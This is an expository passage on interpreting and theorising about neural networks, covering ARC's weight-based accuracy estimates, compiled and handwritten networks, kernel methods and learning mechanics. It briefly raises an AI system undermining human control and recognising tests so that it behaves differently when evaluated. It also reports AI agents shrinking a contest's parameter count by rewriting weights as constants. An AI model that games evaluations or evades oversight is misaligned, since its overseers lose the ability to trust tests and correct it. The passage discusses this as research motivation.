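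Whether the layer works then depends on how accurately a sum of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Only the absolute-value half of ReLU matters, because the other half integrates to zero. The resulting curve is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width w, centred on its phase, has an error of at most w²/2. With n equal rectangles, the total error is at most 2π²/n. For 128 neurons this bound is about 0.15, while the area can be as large as 4/3.

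The limit on the slope is the same for every x, y and z, so one short calculation covers all 3,481 input pairs. The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not to the number of neurons times the number of inputs.

For the main network, Yip and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose partly because the real phases are unevenly spaced, so some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps. The resulting errors partly cancel, but they had no quick way to prove by how much.

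Their analysis also uncovered something that the Pizza formula had missed. In most neurons, the main frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variation in the input, which might seem close to a complete description. Yet the network's scores fitted the Clock formula better (R² = 0.98) than the Pizza formula (0.86). The difference came from a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which adds to the score an amount proportional to

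−cos(θ(x − y)) · cos(θ(x + y − z))

When x and y are opposite each other on the circle, the Pizza score is zero and this term helps most. A small remainder in the neurons' inputs therefore changed which formula described the network's output.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded Gross and colleagues' work, now asks for an estimate instead of a guarantee. An estimate can assume that random errors mostly cancel. ARC's test is whether someone can use a network's weights to predict its accuracy more precisely than they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

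Sampling is hard to beat for estimating a network's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95%, a sample of 1,000 inputs typically gives an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of it. But making the estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many inputs, and sampling is poor at detecting rare failures. ARC wants to know, for example, whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Tests may not reveal this, since such a system might recognise them as tests.

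ARC released *AlgZoo* in 2026 as a challenge to interpretability researchers. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, divided into four families that each perform a different simple task. ARC has spent the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time. At each step the network multiplies its hidden signals h by a fixed matrix W, adds the new number x times a list of weights v, and applies ReLU:

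new h = ReLU(Wh + xv)

After the last number, a further set of weights turns the hidden signals into a score for each position. ARC has analysed three of these networks in detail:

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | About as good as sampling |
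| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to weights for this case that a person can write down and that always give the right answer: v is (1, −1), and W has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If the input is 3 and then 5, the hidden signals are (3, 0) after the first step and ReLU(−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, 0) after the second. For any two numbers, the final signals are ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the active neuron shows which number is smaller.

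The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in some regions two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC also defines a complete explanation by counting coincidences. If an explanation depends on a check that had an even chance of failing, that adds one bit of surprise. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. The explanation of the 10-weight network depends on the signs and rough sizes of its weights (14 bits), four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits) and two near-equalities (about 22 bits). ARC thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

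That analysis covered every region in which the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the approach soon becomes impractical. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and believes its explanation is more or less complete.

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons approximately do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others use these signals to find the largest number when one position is left out. In the sequence 2, 7, 5, for example, leaving out the 7 gives 5, and leaving out either of the other numbers gives 7. ARC also hand-built a network that applies this idea to all ten positions and reaches 99% accuracy.

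Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade version. The approximations also have larger errors for the more complex neurons. ARC would regard an estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

Volunteers have since described more of the network. One found that the signals of four neurons depend almost entirely on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. But these descriptions rely partly on watching the network run. The challenge requires an estimate deduced from the weights, and nobody appears to have met it yet.

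### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. For the absolute-value network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), if x has a standard normal distribution, each neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. We can therefore calculate the network's average output, about 0.8, without sampling.

With more layers, the signals are no longer exactly normal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to approximate the signals' distribution at each layer from the approximation at the previous one. The approximation includes the signals' averages, how they vary together and, in the more detailed versions, how far they depart from a normal distribution. It improves as the layers get wider.

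For random networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, while that many samples would usually contain no such event.

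ARC hopes to extend these methods to trained networks by adapting them at each step of training. Deep networks still pose problems, even when they are random. In 2026 ARC held a contest to improve its estimates, using networks with 32 layers in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

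### Are small networks harder to explain?

Tiny networks may be a misleading test, because a network with few neurons has to compress its method. ARC's handmade network needs 22 neurons for a method that a person can follow, while the trained one uses 16 and is only slightly less accurate. Gromov's trained networks likewise added correctly with fewer neurons than the formula requires. Wider networks are also easier to analyze mathematically, because a sum of rectangles gets closer to the integral as neurons are added. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues don't know whether estimates from the weights can match sampling in narrow networks when high precision is required. A large model might therefore do the same task in a way that is easier to describe.

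ARC replies that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to include how it does them. This is a good reason to expect language models to be harder to explain overall, but it doesn't show that explaining the tiny networks is a necessary step, since a language model might use a different method.

Large models may be tightly packed too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, among the field's core hypotheses. If that is right, a large model has many more neurons but also many more features to fit into them. The clearest evidence that width makes estimation easier comes from networks with random weights, and ARC has no comparable result for trained networks of any width.

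## Networks whose weights are computed without training

Someone who understands a task well enough can sometimes write down the weights of a network that performs it. Gromov did this for modular addition, and the scattering transform and the closed-form denoiser do part of the work of trained image networks. Other methods compute the weights from a program or the equations of a problem, without data. Still others use the whole training set but replace gradient descent with a formula.

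### Programs compiled into transformers

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has instructions that match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as a hidden layer does. A "select" instruction compares positions and marks which ones to use for each position, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions, as attention does. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and "select" marks the first two for a position, that position receives 15.

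*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. One of its programs computes, at every position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An elementwise instruction first replaces each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, so "xacx" becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. Averaging over all positions up to the current one then gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

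Tracr first lists every value that each variable in the program can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are fixed. It then translates each instruction into a block, which is either an attention head or a hidden layer that works as a lookup table. It arranges the blocks in layers so that each block comes after those it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the internal signal, at right angles to those of the other variables, so the variables don't interfere. In the network compiled from the "x" program, the signal consists of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one indicates whether the letter is an "x", and one holds the answer.

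The programmer has to know the whole algorithm in advance, and the resulting network uses more dimensions than it needs. Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress the signals into fewer dimensions, keeping all the other weights fixed. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions. A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but this small amount of gradient descent made its method differ from the one in its source code. The compiled version used a separate direction for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed version stored the position as a single quantity.

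Lindner and colleagues built the compiler Tracr to test interpretability tools on networks whose algorithm is known, and they consider success on such networks a minimum requirement for a tool. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), Tracr relies on biases in the hidden layers, absolute position numbers and signals that no layer rescales, all of which modern architectures have dropped. That paper instead compiles exact circuits into the weights of an already trained language model.

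### A network derived from an optimisation problem

For some problems, the equations determine the weights. In a quadratic program, the task is to choose several quantities to minimize a quadratic function under linear constraints. For example, suppose two power stations must together produce θ units of electricity. Producing P₁ units at the first costs P₁², producing P₂ units at the second costs 3P₂², and the first can produce at most 3 units.

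While demand is low, the cheapest plan gives the first station three quarters of the work, so P₂ = θ/4. At θ = 4 the first station reaches its limit, and the second has to supply everything beyond that, so P₂ = θ − 3. A single ReLU neuron joins the two cases:

P₂ = θ/4 + ¾·ReLU(θ − 4)

The other station's output is P₁ = θ − P₂. The numbers 1/4, 3/4 and 4 come from the costs and the limit, without any solved examples.

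*A Neural Network Framework for Discovering Closed-Form Solutions to Quadratic Programs* (Beylunioğlu, Duimering and Pirnia, 2025) extends this to larger problems. The network first computes the shadow price of each limit, which is the rate at which the minimum falls as that limit is relaxed. In the example, the shadow price is 6·ReLU(θ − 4), which is zero until θ exceeds 4 and the limit starts to affect the solution. A linear layer then computes the rest of the solution from the shadow prices.

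Each combination of active limits has its own linear formula, and the algorithm must find the combinations that occur. It starts with one combination and varies the demand until the network's answer violates the known conditions for an optimum. How the answer violates these conditions shows which limit has become active or inactive. The algorithm then inverts a matrix to compute the new formula and adds it to the network.

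Beylunioğlu and colleagues compared the derived network with a generic network trained on 5,000 solved examples. On a model power grid with 57 connection points, the mean squared error in balancing supply and demand was about 0.005 for the trained network, 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the commercial solver Gurobi, and 2 × 10⁻²⁹ for the derived network using 64-bit numbers. Solving 1,000 such problems took Gurobi 43.6 seconds and the derived network 0.01 seconds. When demand was far outside the range of the training examples, the trained network became much less accurate, while the derived network remained competitive with Gurobi.

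This is one of the few tasks on which a formula clearly beats training, but the method requires a complete mathematical statement of the problem. It guarantees correct answers only for the combinations of limits that the search has found, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The right search pattern also depends on the kinds of limits. A simple pattern was enough when only the power stations had limits, but adding capacity limits on the power lines required a more thorough one.

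### The smallest transformer that adds

In early 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding tools to train a transformer to add two ten-digit numbers, using as few parameters as possible. One produced a network with 6,080 parameters and the other one with 1,644. He then opened the challenge to the public as AdderBoard, with separate rankings for trained and handwritten weights. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and must write the answer one digit at a time using code that would work for any other task. The parameter count includes a weight only once if the network uses it in several places, and excludes fixed waves that encode position.

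| Network | Weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Ganesan's AI agent, October 2026 | Handwritten | 5 | 100% |
| Leader of the handwritten ranking, April 2026 | Handwritten | 10 | 100% |
| Zarechnev's network, March 2026 | Trained | 57 | 100% |
| Leader of the trained ranking, April 2026 | Trained | 62 | 100% |
| Papailiopoulos's smaller starting point | Trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |

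A network written by hand can use a method far from anything training would find. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes one with 36 parameters. One attention head gives each digit a tenth of the weight of the digit before it, so attention adds the two numbers and holds the whole sum as a single quantity. To write each digit of the answer, the network subtracts the value of the digits already written and picks the digit d for which d + 0.5 is closest to what remains, measured in units of the current decimal place. For 36 + 57, the sum is 93, or 9.3 tens. The closest match is 9.5, so the network writes 9. The remaining 3 is exactly halfway between 2.5 and 3.5, so the network needs a small upward adjustment to choose 3.

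This adder needs 64-bit numbers because its signal has to carry as many as 11 digits, and the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use hold only about seven. It also produces enormous scores, which would almost certainly make training unstable, so its author doubts that training could find this solution.

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network that adds numbers digit by digit from the right, using two hidden neurons to detect carries. It places the digits along a 69° arc of a circle. Zarechnev chose the circle and the even spacing beforehand, so training set only the radius, the starting angle and the step between digits. He reached 57 parameters by finding similar or unused weights in larger trained adders and making the next network share or omit them. Training also depended on many sums with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, which almost never appear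 in random examples. With these sums, a 74-parameter network trained successfully from all three random starts he tried, compared with about one in ten without them.

Zarechnev calls the difference in size between the smallest trained network and the smallest handwritten one the discoverability gap. He put it at a factor of 1.43, using handwritten adders with 36 to 40 parameters. With the leading handwritten adder of April 2026, the factor is 5.7. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) reports that an AI agent then designed a 5-parameter adder in eight minutes, which raises the factor to 11. The adder gave the right answer in all 10,010 tests. Its attention uses a wave of period 11, which suits the task because matching digits are 11 places apart when a plus sign separates two ten-digit numbers.

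These factors are rough because they depend on the counting rules. The 36-parameter adder has 95 non-zero weights if every entry of its matrices counts. After the 5-parameter result, Ganesan's agents got the count down to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the code, which he then disallowed. People also contributed more to the trained networks than the gap suggests, since a designer who supplies the circle has already solved part of the problem. No one has proved that 57 is the minimum for training. The contest does show that an architecture can hold a perfect solution much smaller than any that training has found in it, as with the polynomials modulo p that can be solved by hand but not by training.

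### Language models that write weights

A language model, rather than a person, can now write or edit another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term weight-space programming for this in November 2026. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes one of the group's results, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra filled in the weights of game-playing networks. These played better than networks trained for 100 million steps with a standard reinforcement-learning method.

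Later researchers found that the language models were mostly doing what Tracr does. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that the models work out a rule-based strategy and then choose weights that make hidden neurons act as on/off switches. Ordinary programs written by the same models scored higher than their networks. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers from Takehi and colleagues' project and found that 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the nonzero weights were small integers or powers of two. Trained weights do not follow this pattern. One of the paper's own handwritten game-playing networks lost most of its ability to play after a single standard training update.

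Writing weights is harder when the task has no known rules. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions, and showed each model only ten example questions. When free to choose the design, all three avoided transformers and wrote a table of facts (for example, that hollow bones make birds light) and a fixed procedure for matching facts to answers. The results below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and guessing would get about 25% right.

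| Network | Source of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | Gradient descent on 3,358 questions, from a random start | 29.8% |
| Two-layer transformer | Written by Claude | 36.1% |
| Table of facts | Written by Claude, fifth version | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Trained on text, then on the 3,358 questions | 82.1% |

Every answer from the table can be traced to particular facts, and deleting one fact changed about one of the 3,530 test answers. But the comparison with gradient descent from a random start is uneven, because Claude's own training had already given it a great deal of scientific information. The method transfers that information to a second network, so only the second network avoids training.

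Takehi and colleagues edited an existing network, the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that a model that can run the network repeatedly may find such an edit by search, without understanding the weights it changes.

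### Infinitely wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

If the task is available only as examples, a formula can still replace gradient descent for one kind of network. The neural tangent kernel of a network f compares two inputs by multiplying the slopes of the outputs with respect to each weight θ and adding up the results:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (∂f(x)/∂θ)·(∂f(x′)/∂θ)

It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. Under gradient flow, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the output for any input x changes at the rate

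df(x)/dt = −K(x, x₁)(f(x₁) − y₁) − K(x, x₂)(f(x₂) − y₂) − …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training inputs and y₁, y₂ and so on are their targets. This holds for every network, but K normally changes as the weights move, so the equation is hard to solve. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that K stays fixed if the network is infinitely wide and has suitably scaled random starting weights.

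A wide network can change its output without changing any neuron much. Suppose a layer has n neurons and the network divides the sum of their outputs by √n. If each neuron's weights move by about 1/√n, each neuron changes the network's output by about 1/n, so all n together change it by about 1. As n grows, the movement of each neuron shrinks toward zero, but the output still changes enough to fit the data.

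With K fixed, the equation is linear, and training from an output of zero ends at

f(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y

Here K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, and y is the list of targets. With a single training example, the formula reduces to f(x) = y₁·K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), so the prediction is the target y₁ scaled by the kernel similarity between x and x₁, relative to that of x₁ with itself. Statisticians call the method kernel regression. It gives the result of training in one calculation, and Simon and colleagues list it among the solvable settings of deep learning.

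The drawback is that the hidden features never change, which is a problem for tasks such as modular addition. For an ordinary, fully connected network, the kernel depends only on the inner products of the inputs. If x and y are one-hot encoded, as is usual, the inner product of two pairs is 2 if the pairs are identical, 1 if they share only x or only y, and 0 otherwise. The kernel therefore contains no information about which numbers are adjacent. For a pair outside the training set, the score of each answer is the sum of one number that depends on x and another that depends on y. Averaged over the whole addition table, such scores favour right answers no more than wrong ones, because each answer appears exactly once in every row and column.

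Real networks of moderate width avoid this limit by learning weights that form waves. Kernels do better on photographs, where nearby pixels are informative from the start, especially when the architecture includes convolution. But they don't explain how a network learns to represent something its starting weights didn't.

### Features from an average of gradients

A recursive feature machine adds this missing step to kernel regression. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, who developed the method, fit a kernel to the data and then ask which changes to the input affect the fitted function f most. They summarise the answer in a matrix known as the average gradient outer product:

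M = average over the training examples of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f with respect to each input number, so each entry of M averages the product of two slopes. The next round uses M to measure the distance between inputs, as (x − x′)·M(x − x′), and fits the kernel again. For example, if f depends on only the first of two input numbers, every entry of M except the top left is zero, and the next kernel does not depend on the second number. The procedure repeats until M converges. It uses gradients with respect to the inputs but never adjusts weights by gradient descent.

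Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that trained networks follow the same rule. Their neural feature ansatz states that WᵀW is proportional to M, or to a power of M, where W holds the weights entering a layer and M is computed from the gradients with respect to that layer's input. They found close agreement in a range of trained networks. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the layer's input affects the output only through W. If f(x) = g(Wx), then ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, so W is always a factor in M.

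The relation is exact in a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights. In this network, M = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow keep W₂ᵀW₂ equal to W₁W₁ᵀ. Therefore M = (W₁ᵀW₁)², and W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of M. No such general derivation exists for non-linear networks, and Simon and colleagues class the ansatz as an empirical law, like those of Kepler and Hooke in physics.

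The method also learns modular arithmetic. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues trained recursive feature machines on part of the table. Accuracy on unseen pairs was near zero in the first rounds, as expected from the argument about fixed kernels. It then rose suddenly to 100% within a few rounds, although the error on the training pairs was zero throughout. Grokking therefore doesn't require gradient descent or even a neural network. Over the same rounds, M developed blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, like the table for the months of the year. Such blocks pick out waves, and Mallinar and colleagues found the same structure in neural networks trained on the task.

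The machine needed only the examples and a general-purpose kernel, and nobody had to supply the clock face. This makes it the closest of these methods to a true replacement for training, at least on small problems. But it is still a step-by-step search, and each round compares every training example with every other, which requires a lot of computation for large data sets.

### Layers derived from a compression objective

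ReduNet, which Chan, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, derives the architecture as well as the weights. Its goal is to make the signals for each class compact while spreading different classes apart. To measure how widely n signals of d numbers each are spread, it uses

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(nε²))·ZZᵀ)

where Z has one column for each signal, ε is an allowed error, and the determinant, det, measures volume. The objective, called the rate reduction, is the spread of all the signals together minus the average spread within each class.

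Suppose there are two classes with one example each, each signal is a vector of two numbers with length 1, and ε = 1. The average spread within a class is then ½ log 3. If both signals are (1, 0), the overall spread is also ½ log 3, so the rate reduction is zero. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the overall spread is ½ log 4, and the rate reduction is about 0.14. The objective therefore favours signals at right angles.

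Each layer of ReduNet moves the signals one step uphill on this objective:

new z = z + η(Ez − p₁C₁z − p₂C₂z − …)

The matrix E pushes signals towards directions that the data as a whole rarely use, and each Cⱼ pulls in signals that stray from the directions of class j. The factor pⱼ reflects how likely the input is to belong to class j, and η is the step size. Formulas give E and every Cⱼ from the labelled training signals that reach the layer, so ReduNet can be built one layer at a time, from input to output, without correcting earlier layers. If the training set includes every shifted copy of each input, the objective leads to circulant matrices, which are convolutions.

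The designer has to know the classes and the relevant symmetry, and that compression is a good goal. ReduNet was mainly a demonstration on small data sets, and its successor went back to training. That successor, CRATE, which Yu, Buchanan and colleagues presented in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), keeps the idea that each layer should improve a compression objective. One half of a layer compresses the signals towards a set of subspaces and resembles attention. The other half describes the signals with a few patterns from a dictionary, like the network that Zarka and colleagues added to the scattering transform. Gradient descent finds the subspaces and the dictionaries, so the derivation explains the form of each layer but not the values of its weights.

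On ImageNet, a CRATE network with about 23 million parameters ranked the correct class first for 70.8% of images, slightly below an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. CRATE-α, a 2024 version, reached 85.1% with a larger network and more training data. It also had a larger dictionary and learned separate matrices for two steps that use the same matrix in the derivation. As in Zarka and colleagues' network, the separate matrices weakened the connection between the layers and the objective.

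## Whether a general theory of trained networks is possible

Each account so far covers one task, one architecture or one kind of data. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues, a team of fourteen, argued that such results are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. The team includes Karkada, Guth and Kamb, whose work on word embeddings, image classifiers and image generators appears in earlier sections. They give five lines of evidence:

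- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear networks.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Simple empirical laws connect large-scale quantities, such as a network's size and its final loss.
- Theorists have begun to work out how training settings such as the learning rate affect the result, and how to change them as a network grows.
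- Networks with different architectures and training data often behave alike and learn similar representations.

### Laws for averages, not for single weights

The best-known empirical laws are scaling laws. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives their typical form:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers measure α and β, but nobody can yet predict them reliably from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues regard such a prediction as a decisive test of any theory of scaling.

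Theorists can explain more of a second law, which concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the most curved direction. When gradient descent uses the whole data set and a learning rate η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. The simplest loss with sharpness s is ½sw², and one training step changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.1, then 2/η is 20. At a sharpness of 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w oscillates around zero and shrinks, but at 21 each step multiplies it by −1.1 and the oscillations grow. In a real network, the growing oscillations push the weights towards less curved regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists have not yet explained why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

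Neither law involves individual weights. Learning mechanics aims to predict coarse statistics and average behaviour, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Simon and colleagues write that a theory that described everything would be like a map as large as the world. Their focus on average behaviour makes their programme closer to ARC's estimates than to the worst-case proofs of Gross and colleagues.

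Learning mechanics has been described as the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. Learning mechanics would explain why mechanisms form during training. It would also test assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's internal signals. Interpretability would supply discoveries to explain, such as the waves found in networks trained on modular addition.

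The division also reflects a limit on what mathematics can express. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues invite the reader to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. Nobody can, which they say is why people invented deep learning. Even a successful learning mechanics would therefore predict how training goes on such tasks rather than replace it.

### Objections to learning mechanics

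The most obvious objection to a general theory is that researchers have looked for one for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has given theorists many new regularities to measure, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Past failure is therefore weak evidence against a theory, but their reply gives no evidence that one will be found.

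Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple to explain language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of parts of the process are already useful. Their main example is a rule called μP. Normally the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again on each larger and more expensive network. μP adjusts the learning rate and starting weights for width so that the best base learning rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can find it on a small network. The rule comes from an infinite-width limit in which features change during training, unlike the limit behind the neural tangent kernel.

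In *Quick Paper Review*, written for interpretability researchers on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer finds the case for some theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that the field has mostly explained known facts, and that engineers could have found μP, the notable exception, by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers had told the reviewer that this kind of academic theory didn't help with language models. Simon and colleagues say in the blog post accompanying their paper that μP is used in production-scale training, but neither they nor the reviewer gives details.

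The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics isn't meant to find the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could not be used to check one for safety. Simon and colleagues would probably agree, since they leave that job to interpretability. The reviewer still recommends that serious interpretability researchers at least skim the paper, and praises it for stating its arguments clearly enough to challenge.

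### A theory of data

Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns that structure. In the comments on the review, one reader argued that theories of learning have become quite sophisticated but still explain little about leading language models, so the missing part is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too.

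The earlier cases support the reviewer on this point. Co-occurrence counts predict word embeddings only when combined with a theory of how training compresses the counts. In the example with two-pixel images, the same training set led to two, four or infinitely many generated images, depending on the denoiser.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how the choice between two solutions can depend on the amount of data. They use a result from Bayesian statistics, where a learner assigns probabilities to all possible weights. With n training examples, the learner approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

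n·ℓ + λ·log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has ℓ = 0.01 and λ = 5, and a complex one has ℓ = 0 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples the values are about 45 and 69, so the learner prefers the simple solution even though it is less accurate. With 10,000 examples they are about 146 and 92, and the preference is reversed.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be a dangerous approximation of what the designers wanted. They argue that AI developers mostly try to shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, and so need to know which structures that data will produce. However, the formula applies to Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may reach a different solution.

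### Wolfram's argument from irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that there will be no general science of machine learning in the traditional mathematical sense. He bases this on computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose result can only be found by running every step. Wolfram thinks that training picks out complicated computations with this property because they happen to give the right answers. He compares a trained network to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, with no deeper explanation for its pattern.

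Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid in which each cell follows one of two fixed rules. He wanted a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps, so he switched the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept every change that didn't make the result worse. This search reliably succeeded, but most of its solutions were complicated and had no mechanism that he could identify. It normally missed a simple solution that used the second rule at just one well-chosen place.

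The experiment shows that a search can miss a simple solution and find a messy one, as the contest for the smallest adder also suggests. But it doesn't rule out a shorter description of the messy solution. The weights of networks trained to multiply modulo 97 also looked irregular until researchers reordered the numbers and found waves. Wolfram's search also had nothing like weight decay, which removed the remnants of unneeded frequencies in the grokking experiments.

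Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and that large networks produce smooth training curves. He doubts only that such regularities will reveal how a network processes information. His argument is therefore compatible with the laws that researchers in learning mechanics are looking for, and is a greater problem for anyone who hopes to explain every neuron. ARC's 432-weight network, most of which went unexplained for a long time, fits his view better than the networks that learned modular addition do.

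### The difficulty of finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that performs a given task by itself. A network with only 100 connections has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, too many to test individually. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites a proof by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, and the circuit they find can depend heavily on how they measure performance and how much performance loss they accept.

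A proof of this kind rules out an efficient method that works for every network. It leaves open whether the networks that training produces are easier to analyze, and an explanation doesn't have to use the smallest possible circuit. Nanda and colleagues noticed periodic patterns in their transformer's weights and used the symmetry of the task to explain the rest, without searching through all its parts.

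The instability of circuits is a more practical problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that rewording the prompts can markedly change the circuit found for the same task. Some circuits may therefore describe a set of prompts more than the network's method. The paper partly addresses this by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it.

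### Do large models learn the same representations?

Theorists would have to start again with each network if every network represented the world in its own way. A behaviour that many different systems share probably comes from something they have in common, which should make it simpler to describe. Simon and colleagues therefore list how similar different networks' representations are as one of their main open questions.

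Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the images that the vision model places nearest to it and the captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists. Scores were higher for better language models and for better vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly. One explanation Huh and colleagues suggest is that the more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer suitable representations exist.

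Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when nothing is shared. Wider layers produce more chance similarity on a limited sample. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and calculated the scores again. They took the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed as the new zero:

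corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a measure that uses the similarities between all pairs of items. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. In their view, this refines the original hypothesis without refuting it.

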